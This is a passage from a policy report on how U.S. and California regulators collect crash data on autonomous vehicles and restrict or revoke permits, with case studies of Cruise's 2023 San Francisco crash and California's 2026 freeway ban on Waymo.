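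When nobody is aboard a test vehicle, bystanders depend mostly on the software and on the evidence the company gathered before it removed the safety driver. Removing the driver can be reasonable, because software that has performed well in testing may be safer alone than weaker software supervised by a bored person. A company that can't rely on a person to catch mistakes also has more reason to find them before removing the driver.

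Much of the evidence on how well the software performs comes from supervised driving, so it depends on how attentive the safety drivers were. If a distracted safety driver misses a failure and no crash follows, the failure does not appear in the company's reports to the state, and the software looks better than it is.

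## What operators must report

Regulators learn about most AV failures from the companies that run the vehicles. In the United States, companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA under its Standing General Order of 2021. California also collects data on system failures, stalled cars, hard braking and mileage. Companies in the California Public Utilities Commission's AV programmes file separate reports with the commission.

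### Who reports under the federal order

Before 2021, NHTSA had few timely sources of information about crashes involving automated driving, and the information it received was inconsistent across manufacturers, according to its guide *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Federal law lets the agency require anyone to file reports, and it used that power to issue the standing general order. It has amended the order three times, and the current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025.

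The order binds only the companies that NHTSA has served with it. NHTSA's May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), puts their number at 106. They include carmakers such as Ford and BMW, AV developers such as Aurora and Nuro, and suppliers such as Bosch and Nvidia. The order does not apply to a new company until NHTSA adds it, and it never applies to private car owners.

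Under the order, a prototype test car with a safety driver has an ADS if its maker intends the finished software to do all the driving. Whether this includes the software in Tesla customers' cars is as uncertain as it is under California's definition. The answer matters because companies have to report fewer crashes for Level 2 driver assistance.

### The 30-second rule, "crash" and "notice"

A company must report a crash only if it happened on a publicly accessible road and the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. An attempt to switch the system on counts as engagement, even if the car rejected it.

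Because of the 30-second window, operators must report a crash even if the software shuts off just before impact. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car in California hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its software shutting down. The software had wrongly processed a tiny rounding error as a fault in the car's position, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Without the window, Pony.ai could have treated the crash as one that happened while the software wasn't driving.

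The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and AV developers, asked NHTSA to shorten the window to five seconds, in line with international rules. Operators would still have to report the Pony.ai crash, but not a crash ten seconds after the software handed control to an unready driver. NHTSA kept the longer window partly to catch confused handovers like that.

A "crash" is any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, injury, death or any property damage. A company's vehicle can be involved in a crash without touching anything. If an AV brakes suddenly and someone alleges that this made another car hit a cyclist, the AV's operator must treat the collision as a crash involving its vehicle.

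"Notice" means information from any source and in any form, including a news report, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit, even if the company has not verified it. The deadline runs from the day the company receives notice, which may be much later than the day of the crash.

### Deadlines and penalties

| | Which crashes | Which systems | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-day report | Someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment, a vehicle strikes a vulnerable road user, or an airbag inflates. For an ADS, also any crash after which a vehicle needs towing | ADS and Level 2 | Five calendar days after notice |
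| Monthly report | Other crashes with damage likely to exceed $1,000. Below that, only if the company's vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or an object | ADS | 15th of the month after notice |
| Update | Crashes already in a five-day report, if the company receives materially new information on certain points | ADS and Level 2 | 15th of the month after the new information |

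The five-day criteria apply to everyone in the crash, so if an AV bumps a parked car and the parked car's airbag inflates, the AV's operator has five days to report it. An operator that fails to report on time, fully or truthfully faces a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

### What changed in 2025

Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes and need to update a report only when they have something new to add. They previously had one day and had to update the report after ten days, according to the law firm Buchalter's guide *NHTSA's Reporting Requirements re ADAS/ADS Technologies* (2023).

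The 2025 amendment also ended several kinds of duplicate or empty reports. Companies had been filing a report every month even if they had no crashes, and several companies had been reporting the same crash with the same information. NHTSA expects the industry to spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from an estimated 31,319.

Two of the changes exclude some crashes from reporting. The $1,000 threshold for minor damage is new, and towing no longer triggers a report if the car was using Level 2 driver assistance. NHTSA defends the threshold by saying that, in the thousands of reports it has handled, minor "fender benders" seldom gave it anything to act on.

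In the spring of 2026 NHTSA asked for public comments on keeping the order. It received fourteen, four of them from one person, and decided to leave the order as it was. It does not appear to have amended the order since. The reporting duty lasts until April 2028.

NHTSA also needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to collect this information. The last approval, from March 2023, was for three years, and the May 2026 notice was part of NHTSA's request to reinstate that approval. Companies kept reporting in the meantime, and NHTSA's published data run to May 15, 2026.

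### Three incidents under the federal rules

Suppose a test AV pulling slowly out of a parking space on a city street touches a child on a scooter, and the child does not go to hospital. The contact counts as a crash if the child has a grazed knee or the scooter has a scratch. Because the AV struck a vulnerable road user, the company must then report the crash within five days. A parent's allegation of an injury is enough for the contact to count as a crash, even if the company disagrees.

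If a contact causes no injury or damage, and no one alleges that it did, it does not meet the definition of a crash and the company has no duty to report it. This is odd, because software that fails to notice a child at walking pace has the same fault whether or not the child is bruised.

Suppose another car hits the rear bumper of an AV waiting at a red light. The damage is $800, nobody is hurt and both cars drive away. The company does not have to report this, because the damage is below $1,000, another vehicle was involved and the AV did not strike anything. If the damage were $1,200, the collision would go in the monthly report. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that sensors are expensive enough for a minor collision to exceed the threshold, so the same collision may be reportable only if the car has sensors in its bumper.

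NHTSA wrote this rule to filter out crashes in which someone else hit a stationary AV. But it may also filter out crashes the AV helped cause, such as when an AV brakes hard for a plastic bag and has stopped by the time the car behind hits it. The agency acknowledges that automated vehicles can contribute to crashes while stationary, and relies on the five-day rule to get reports of the serious ones.

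In the last case, the AV clips a gate at the entrance to a public car park and causes $300 of damage. This is the least costly of the three incidents, but the company must include it in a monthly report because the AV was the only vehicle involved. When a car hits a gate, the most likely explanation is a fault in the car. The same collision inside a closed depot would not count, because the depot is not a publicly accessible road.

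| Incident | Vehicle with an ADS | Car using Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with a child, some injury or damage alleged | Five-day report | Five-day report |
| Contact with a child, no injury or damage alleged | No report | No report |
| Hit from behind while stationary, $800 of damage | No report | No report |
| Hit from behind while stationary, $1,200 of damage | Monthly report | No report |
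| Hits a gate, $300 of damage | Monthly report | No report |

### California's disengagement reports

Until 2026, companies testing in California had to send the DMV a yearly report on every test vehicle. It gave the miles driven in autonomous mode, the number of disengagements and the reason for each. Journalists and investors used the figures to rank companies by miles per disengagement.

Ranking companies by their disengagement rates was a poor guide to safety. Suppose two companies test identical software for 10,000 miles each. One tells its safety drivers to take over whenever they have any doubt, and reports 50 disengagements. The other tells them to wait until the car is clearly about to do something dangerous, and reports five. The second company looks ten times better, but it has exposed other road users to more risk. A company's figure could also improve because it chose easy streets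 or because a safety driver was not paying attention.

The California DMV gave a similar reason for abolishing the reports. It said they mixed routine and precautionary interventions with real failures, so they reflected a company's operating decisions and caution more than its software.

The reports also did not cover deployment. In the year to November 2025, companies tested for more than 9 million miles in California, nearly half of them driverless, and the disengagement rule covered all of this testing. California did not require companies with deployment permits to report disengagements or crashes from their commercial service, although the California Assembly Transportation Committee notes that the DMV received crash data anyway.

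### California's new measures

The 2026 rules replaced the yearly report with several kinds of data, which companies submit monthly or quarterly.

| Measure | What counts | Permits covered |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Crash reports in the federal format | Testing and deployment |
| System failures | A safety driver takes over because a malfunction stops the software from driving reliably | Testing and deployment |
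| Immobilizations | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot go on until someone retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely | Testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | The car loses at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second | Testing |
| Miles driven | Total distance | Testing and deployment |

Counting system failures removes most of the noise from the old disengagement count, but it may also exclude some of the most useful cases. If the safety driver in Tempe had been watching the road in 2018 and had braked for Elaine Herzberg, California's old rules would have counted that as a disengagement. But Uber's software was working as designed, so a company could now argue that taking over in such a case is not a response to a malfunction. The DMV could answer with a broader reading, because its definition includes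 situations in which the software's performance is "degraded or inhibited".

Before the new rules, the DMV learned of immobilized cars only from social media and the news. San Francisco's transport authority told the Public Utilities Commission in January 2023 that stops had lasted from minutes to hours, and that the city had probably heard of only a fraction of them. Most of the reported stops happened late at night, when few people were around to notice, and many witnesses would not have thought to call the emergency services.

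Companies must now report the length of each stop and the speed limit of the road. They must also report whether the car was on railway tracks, whether it blocked an emergency crew and whether other cars in the fleet stopped at the same time. The committee's list does not include the cause of the stop, which could matter because activists stopped some cars in 2023 by placing traffic cones on their bonnets.

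The definition of "immobilized" does not cover a car that gets moving again on a remote assistant's advice, however long it blocked the road, because nobody had to drive it. This could exclude many stoppages. When Waymo cars stopped across San Francisco during the power cut of December 2025, many were waiting for remote staff to confirm what to do.

Hard braking is relevant because other drivers often run into the back of AVs. A study that the committee cites found that 58% of the AV crashes reported to the California DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. Companies have to report where the car braked, how much speed it lost and what kind of object it was reacting to. The reporting threshold is a little over half the braking force that police measured in Tempe. The rule applies only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, so companies don't have to report a test car that brakes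 violently on a 25 mph residential street, where children are more likely to be about.

Since July 2026 police officers have also been able to issue a notice when they see an AV break a traffic law, as Covington explains. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer judged the car a clear danger to others. The DMV can then ask for video and data on the car's speed, braking and steering. There are far fewer of these notices than company reports, but they come from witnesses outside the company.

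### The Public Utilities Commission's quarterly reports

Companies in the commission's AV programmes also file quarterly reports on their passenger service, with data on trips, miles driven with and without passengers, and rides for people who use wheelchairs. The commission uses these reports mainly to see how the service works for passengers and which neighbourhoods it reaches.

These mileage figures also help in assessing safety, because crashes can be compared with the distance driven. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, with passengers aboard for 32.3 million of them. This reporting duty does not apply to Tesla's Bay Area service, which is outside the AV programmes.

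### Early warning and comparative safety

NHTSA calls the Standing General Order an "early-warning mechanism". The agency checks reports of individual crashes for signs of a defect and decides which crashes to investigate. It says the order is not designed to compare companies' safety.

On those terms, the order has had some success. NHTSA says the Level 2 reports alone have contributed to many investigations, and it cited that record when it rejected the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's request to drop Level 2 from the order. The Alliance had argued that a driver who must stay attentive is responsible for the car, and that NHTSA can learn of defects from customer complaints and other reports carmakers already file.

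The public and state governments also want to know whether these vehicles are safe enough, which the federal data cannot show without mileage. Since 2021 companies have reported 1,352 crashes in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas, according to the California committee. These numbers mostly reflect where the cars operate. A company with 100 crashes in 50 million miles has one-fifth the crash rate of a company with 10 crashes in a million miles, though it has reported ten times as many crashes.

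Some commenters asked NHTSA to collect fleet mileage. The agency replied that this would change the purpose of the order and add to the burden, and that it can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation. That is reasonable for an agency looking for defects, since one badly handled crossing can justify an investigation at any mileage. It is a weaker defence of leaving mileage out of the public data. Operators already know their mileage and could add one number a month with little effort. Even the Alliance, which wants less reporting under the order, complains that the data lack context because they do not account for the number of vehicles or miles. Researchers who calculate crash rates have to find the mileage elsewhere, often from the companies.

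The order also leaves out near-misses. If an AV fails to see a cyclist, who swerves and escapes unhurt, the operator has nothing to report to NHTSA because no crash occurred. The agency refused to add near-misses because of the burden. It relies instead on news reports and on complaints, which anyone who sees a dangerous AV can submit. The cyclist would have to know that they could complain, and usually would not know whether the software was driving.

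A better reason for NHTSA's caution is that there is no agreed definition of a near-miss. If each company chose its own, lax companies would benefit, as they did with the disengagement reports. California's rule on hard braking avoids this by using a measured threshold that a computer can apply to every trip. NHTSA could in principle do the same with the distance or time by which a car avoided a pedestrian, but a threshold strict enough to catch real dangers would also catch much ordinary city driving.

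### Crashes that companies miss or report late

A company has to report only the crashes it knows about, and it has only a limited duty to look for others. This matters most for Level 2 driver assistance, because customers own the cars and many models send the manufacturer little or no data after a crash. NHTSA warns that some crashes are missing from its data for this reason, and that a company with better data links may seem to have more crashes than one that hears of them only from customers.

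The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) gave two examples, from an NTSB investigation, of how Ford learned of fatal crashes. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate its BlueCruise driver assistance, but had not set up the system to transmit crash data for reporting under the order. It learned of a crash in San Antonio from social media two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia after a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company.

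Consumer Reports wants any manufacturer that is technically able to monitor its cars to have a duty to identify crashes. NHTSA replied that its definition of notice already covers information from any source, not just data sent by the car. That does not address the proposal, because even the broadest definition of notice gives a company no reason to build a system that would alert it to crashes sooner. Ford, for example, could hardly report a crash it had not yet heard about.

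The industry considers the same definition too demanding. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says that because notice can come from anywhere, carmakers have to review every crash they hear of to see whether it is reportable. They received an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year between 2018 and 2022 under a separate reporting rule. Most of that work would remain even if NHTSA adopted Consumer Reports' proposal, because a manufacturer with automatic crash data would still have to check claims that came in by other routes.

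Robotaxi operators usually learn of a crash at once and in detail, because their cars carry many sensors and stay in contact with the company. But a company can still leave things out of its report, as Cruise did in its account of a 2023 crash in San Francisco. Companies have also reported automated driving systems as Level 2 driver assistance, and the reverse, and NHTSA is working with them on corrections.

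Some reports arrive long after the deadline. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla because many of its reports concerned crashes from several months earlier. Tesla should have reported most of these crashes within one or five days of learning of them. The company blamed a problem with its data collection and said it had fixed it. Outsiders would struggle to detect a shorter delay because the public data give only the month and year of an incident.

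Several commenters wanted an independent party to verify the reports. NHTSA refused, arguing that verification would slow down reports that are meant to arrive while the evidence is fresh. It compares the reports with police reports, news stories and complaints, and investigates some crashes itself. The need for speed is a reason to accept a first report unverified, but not a reason against having a sample of reports checked months later.

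### Redacted accounts

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, after removing personal details and anything a company has claimed as confidential business information. A company can claim confidentiality for only three fields: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the company's narrative of what happened. It must mark the specific words in the narrative that it wants to keep secret. NHTSA withholds the claimed material until its chief counsel has ruled on the claim.

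These are the fields an outsider would most want to read. If the company in the parking example redacted all three, the public file would show that the car had struck a vulnerable road user and how severe the alleged injury was. Readers could not tell whether the child had come from behind a parked van, whether the car was driving in conditions its makers had excluded, or whether the same software version had been involved in earlier crashes.

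Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details are trade secrets, but argues that the account of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, and the transport departments of Virginia and Texas also commented on the public data. NHTSA groups their comments with others that raised concerns about confidentiality and about whether anyone can verify that the public reports are accurate and complete.

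NHTSA replies that federal law forbids it to release confidential business information to anyone, including state governments, and that it has already limited confidentiality claims to three fields. It promised to keep reviewing whether it can release more. The legal argument is sound when a claim is valid. But NHTSA controls how often it accepts claims and how quickly it rules on them, and ruling promptly on each crash narrative would address much of the criticism without a change in the law.

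Texas authorises commercial driverless services largely on the companies' own written statements, but its officials see the same redacted file as the public. A state that wants more information has to require its own reports, as California does.

### Wider data sharing and a permanent rule

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, supports a single national data repository, provided that states and cities may not impose separate reporting requirements. NHTSA is sympathetic. One aim of its AV policy is to replace what the agency regards as an onerous patchwork of state rules, and for now it encourages states to match its reporting format. Ending separate state reporting would save companies effort, but under the current federal order the country would lose the data on immobilized cars and hard braking that California has just begun to collect.

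NHTSA has considered collecting more information itself. NTEA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) describes the agency's stalled voluntary programme, whose participants would have submitted periodic and event-based reports and had independent assessors examine their safety processes. Because participation was optional, the programme would probably have attracted the companies with the least to hide. In a Consumer Reports survey of 2,228 American adults in January 2026, 89% said AV companies should have to report collisions and other incidents that jeopardise safety, a broader duty than the federal order imposes.

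NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a regulation (RIN 2127-AM63). Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* reported that the agency expected to publish a proposal in November 2025. In May 2026 NHTSA still said it might publish one, and there has been no sign of a proposal since.

A regulation would not expire in 2028, and NHTSA would have to consult the public before weakening it. The Alliance also wants a formal rule. It argues that a duty this broad should go through public consultation, because Level 2 features were in about a quarter of new vehicles when NHTSA issued the order and will soon be in most of them. The consultation would reopen the arguments about mileage, near-misses and notice, and either side could end up with less than it has now. California's 2026 rules require companies to keep sending the state crash reports in the federal format even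 if NHTSA withdraws the order.

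## How permission is restricted or withdrawn

When a report, a complaint or a video suggests that a company's cars are dangerous, California officials can do anything from sending a written notice to revoking the company's permit. The federal government has fewer options and acts more slowly, but its actions apply in every state.

### California's powers

The mildest tool is the notice of noncompliance that police issue when an AV breaks a traffic law. The notice carries no fine and isn't contested in court, but the DMV can use it as evidence for a stricter measure.

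Local emergency officials can send a company an electronic message ordering its AVs out of an area, such as the streets around a fire. The California DMV gives the company two minutes from receiving the message to direct its cars to leave, and no AV may enter until the incident is over. If its cars break the order, the DMV may restrict or suspend the company's permit. One message covers a company's whole fleet, so a fire captain does not have to deal with the cars one by one. The message does little about a car that has stalled across a junction and cannot drive itself away.

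The DMV can also limit how many cars a company runs, where they go, how fast they drive and in what weather. In August 2023, after a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire engine in San Francisco, Cruise halved its fleet at the DMV's request, to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can order such a cut. It can also restrict only the driving affected by a fault, so a company whose cars handle heavy rain badly can keep driving in dry weather.

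A suspension stops everything the permit allows until the company satisfies the DMV that it has fixed the problem. A revocation ends the permit, and the company has to apply again to resume testing. The DMV suspended Pony.ai's driverless testing permit after one of its test cars hit a road divider in October 2021. In May 2022 it revoked the company's permit to test with safety drivers, because Pony.ai had failed to monitor the drivers' driving records. Nobody had been hurt in either case.

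A state can act without a permit system if an official is willing to, as Arizona's governor did in suspending Uber's testing in 2018.

### Investigations, recalls and fines

An NHTSA investigation begins with a preliminary evaluation, which may lead to a longer engineering analysis. If the company then refuses a request for a recall, NHTSA must publish an initial decision and hear the company's case before it can order one, and the company can challenge the order in court. Companies nearly always recall before that point. A company that concludes on its own that its product has a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days.

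NHTSA can also seek civil penalties from companies that recall vehicles too late or misreport crashes. These penalties are for past violations and do not take the companies' cars off the road.

### Why a state can act faster

A state with a permit system can act quickly because a company needs its permission to drive there. If the DMV finds an imminent hazard, it can withdraw that permission before anyone knows the cause, and the company then has to show that it has corrected the fault. Under federal law, by contrast, the car is legal until somebody establishes a defect, which usually requires finding the cause.

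The DMV suspended Pony.ai's driverless permit about three weeks after the company's crash. A federal recall of three cars followed the next March.

Deciding that a series of incidents amounts to a defect usually takes longer than the repair, because a robotaxi company can update its whole fleet remotely. A recall does not by itself take cars off the road while the company works on the remedy. In practice, that has depended on the company pausing its own service or a state ordering it to.

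An official who acts before the cause of an incident is known may stop cars that were not at fault. A state's order also applies only within its borders, whereas a recall covers every affected vehicle in the country.

### Cruise in San Francisco

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard but struck her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and followed its routine of pulling over to the kerb, dragging the woman under the car for about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

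Cruise's staff met state and federal officials the next day. According to the DMV's suspension order, the video Cruise showed the department ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from the company mentioned that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on October 13.

Cruise said that it had shown the DMV the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, reported in January 2024 that employees had intended the full video to show officials what had happened, but that a poor internet connection had interfered in some of the meetings. More than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings. By the firm's account, officials missed this, the most important fact about the crash, because employees did not point it out. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial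 attitude to regulators, and did not find that anyone had set out to deceive them.

Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order also left out the dragging.

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, 22 days after the crash and 11 days after receiving the full video. It did so mainly on the grounds that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test in California with safety drivers. Two days later it stopped driverless operation nationwide, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how the software behaves after a collision. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned that month.

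The fines came later and were small.

| Authority | Date | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| U.S. Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 | Filing a false report to influence a federal investigation |

General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, so penalties of about $2.1 million could hardly have changed its plans. Losing permission to operate in its main market did much more damage. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. The suspension was therefore probably not the only cause, although it had also set Cruise back a year against Waymo while the company rebuilt trust. The California Assembly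 lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator.

The case suggests that concealing a crash harms a company more than the crash itself. It also exposed a weakness in oversight, since the DMV learned of the dragging only by talking to another agency that already knew about it.

### Waymo in freeway work zones

No one was hurt in the incidents that led California to restrict Waymo in 2026. The company disclosed many of the details itself, and most of the early chronology comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filled in.

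| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | One car, then five, drive past ramp closure signs into planned freeway work zones in Phoenix | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how its cars handle closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day |
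| June 8 | | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| June 16 to 29 | | Waymo updates the software, and starts returning to freeways on June 25 |
| July 29 | | Waymo begins offering freeway rides to the public again, in Phoenix first |
| November 5 | Three cars enter an active closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame | |
| November 6 | A car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco | |
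| November 11 | | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways |
| November 19 | | Waymo files two more recalls |

The recall report gives two reasons for the spring incidents. In some, the software failed to recognise a work zone. In others, it gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards and so drove into the closed lanes.

The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all those able to drive on freeways without a person aboard. In the version that NHTSA received on June 17, Waymo promised software improvements but gave no details because it had not yet deployed a remedy. The July version described updated software that was better at recognising work zones, ranked them above other hazards and slowed the car if it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its procedures for avoiding planned closures and let remote assistants do more to help a car that had entered one.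 In a statement that Gizmodo quoted, Waymo said it was resuming freeway driving across its whole service area, "including areas with construction".

Philip Koopman objected to this approach in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, written after the June recall. He compared the work-zone incidents with two earlier problems, cars driving into floodwater and cars passing stopped school buses. In all three, Waymo applied a fix, kept operating, had further incidents and issued a recall only after prominent news coverage. Koopman grants that this does not prove the publicity caused the recalls. The criticism is fair for April and May, when Waymo returned to the freeways after its first set of changes and had seven more work-zone entries in a single day. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo announced the May freeway pause a day after it had suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio,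 Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and flooded roads.

The November incidents are harder for Waymo to explain because they came after a full recall remedy, not just a quick fix. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes a widely shared video of the encounter on Interstate 280. Highway patrol officers were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars weave across the lanes to slow the traffic behind them. When the Waymo car tried to get past, an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down.

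### The order of November 11

The DMV found that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering zones where people were working. DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman said the new incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions", which had followed the incidents of May 18 (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). In its filing, Waymo attributes the May restrictions to its own Field Safety Committee.

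The order changed both of Waymo's driverless permits, one for deployment and one for testing. If the DMV had restricted only the deployment permit, Waymo could have sent empty driverless cars onto the same freeways as tests, with the same danger to road workers. The order did not restrict driving on city streets, where Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain, and the DMV will decide whether they may return to the freeways.

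Waymo said it was working with the DMV, and paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets while it reviewed its performance. It pointed out that the incidents on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company will keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car. This testing is a sensible way to gather the evidence the DMV wants, but it makes road workers' safety depend on the specialist's attention at speeds that leave little time to react.

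The DMV did not announce the restriction until November 17, six days after it took effect. Until then, road crews and passengers had no official notice that the state considered the cars an imminent hazard.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported the two new recalls a few days later. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns junctions where a person is directing traffic. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the second fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals and reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, links the first recall to 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software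 recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report that Waymo had already deployed the update for police signals.

At the end of November, Waymo still had no final remedy for the closed lanes. By early December, there was no sign that the DMV had lifted the restriction, and the agency had given no timetable for deciding.

### Blocked emergency crews

City officials had been complaining about robotaxis interfering with fire crews since at least 2023. On July 8, 2026, NHTSA told AV developers across the industry to present solutions by the end of the month. Popa (2026), in *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, reports that the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, described a "clear pattern" of cars driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances and firefighters. The cars had also failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and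 traffic cones.

Companies had reason to comply with NHTSA's demand because the agency might treat the behaviour as a safety defect if they did not correct it. The demand was not a recall or a rule, and it specified no penalties. Morrison told Bloomberg that emergency crews do not bring extra people to drive the cars away, and that the agency would meet developers in the coming weeks.

Waymo's November recall over hand signals shows that a company can treat a failure to follow a police officer's directions as a defect. It is unclear whether NHTSA's demand contributed to the recall, and the California order would explain the timing at least as well.

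### Whether oversight worked or came too late

Defenders of the present system can point out that each fault led to a correction. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits within about three weeks of the crash, and its driverless cars never carried the public in San Francisco again. The DMV restricted Waymo six days after its cars entered the Burlingame closure, before anyone was hurt. The restriction covered the dangerous roads and left the rest of the service running. The federal recalls put the faults on a public record and applied beyond California. A regulator that insisted on foreseeing every unusual road closure would have kept the cars off freeways indefinitely, even though the great majority of trips caused no trouble.

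A critic could object that each measure followed an incident that had already put workers, police or pedestrians at risk. Waymo's cars first entered a closed work zone on April 11, and the DMV's order came exactly seven months later, after the 13 entries listed in Waymo's June report, a recall and more entries in the autumn. In June Waymo diagnosed the fault, wrote the remedy and decided when to return, and the recall process did not require NHTSA to test the remedy first. The DMV got the facts about Cruise late, though it suspended the company quickly once it had them.

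The disagreement is partly about how to count an incident that injures nobody. If Waymo's cars moved slowly once inside a closure and reliably avoided people, the entries were warnings that did little harm. But the June report describes cars that may drive "at speed" in work zones. If the cars would not have stopped for a worker in the lane, the absence of injuries was partly luck. Judging how much would require knowing how many closures Waymo's cars passed correctly and how often human drivers also enter closed lanes. Waymo has the first figure and could publish it. Its good overall crash record does not answer the question, because cars that are safe on average across all their miles can still pose a specific danger to a small group of people.

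The critic's case is stronger on Waymo than on Cruise. The DMV could not have acted sooner on a fact Cruise's staff had not disclosed. With Waymo, the state knew about the work zones after May 18 and could have required evidence of the fix before driverless cars returned to the freeways in the summer, as it does now.

### Planned federal rules on driving behaviour

By January 2029, NHTSA hopes to finish performance standards for how AVs drive (RIN 2127-AM99). According to Bloomberg's interview with Morrison, published in Claims Journal as *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), the agency will first ask the public and the industry which "behavioral competencies" an AV should have, then design tests to measure them. Morrison wants the standards to be objective enough for a manufacturer to know for certain whether its vehicle passes.

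NHTSA's first guidance on AVs, in 2016, already listed abilities that researchers at the University of California had identified, including responding to work zones, emergency vehicles and police officers directing traffic. Companies did not have to demonstrate any of them.

A mandatory test could make companies find some faults before their cars drive on public roads. A car that does not recognise a row of cones would probably fail on a track. Waymo's other fault, in which avoiding a different hazard took priority over the closure, would appear only if the test presented a closure and another hazard together. Since manufacturers would know the tests in advance, they could also tune their software to pass them. NHTSA would still need reports from the road to learn about combinations of hazards that its tests left out.

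## How much risk a test may impose

In November 2026, California called Waymo's driverless cars an imminent hazard on its freeways. On city streets, the same cars have less than a fifth as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers. Whether a regulator should allow cars like these, or a newcomer's prototype with almost no record, depends on how much risk a company may impose on others while it develops its software. Most testing laws use phrases such as "unreasonable risk" and give no number.

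### Four standards

The strictest standard is that a test may add no risk at all, which the European Union's condition for trials before approval literally requires. This is harder for a test to meet than for a taxi service, because a paid ride often replaces a trip that a person would have driven. An empty test car replaces nobody's driving, so all of its risk is extra.

A more common standard is the average human driver. It permits any car that crashes no more often per mile than people do on the same roads, and the EU applies a version of it to approved vehicles. But the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a car could pass and still drive worse than most sober adults.

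Britain's 2024 Act and the new United Nations rules compare the car with a careful or competent driver. This standard permits fewer cars, and it is harder to check because nobody records how many miles careful people drive.

The most permissive standard would let a car be more dangerous than human drivers for a while if testing it will prevent more deaths later than it causes. A government that lets a company test unproven software accepts this tradeoff to some degree, unless the safety driver corrects all the software's mistakes.

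Suppose that average drivers have four injury crashes per million miles on a certain road and careful drivers have two. The standards would treat three test cars as follows.

| Test car's injury crashes per million miles | No added risk | Average driver | Careful driver | Temporary excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only if it replaces human driving | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| 3 | Only if it replaces human driving | Permitted | Not permitted | Permitted |
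| 6 | Not permitted | Not permitted | Not permitted | Permitted if it saves enough lives later |

### What a crash-free record can prove

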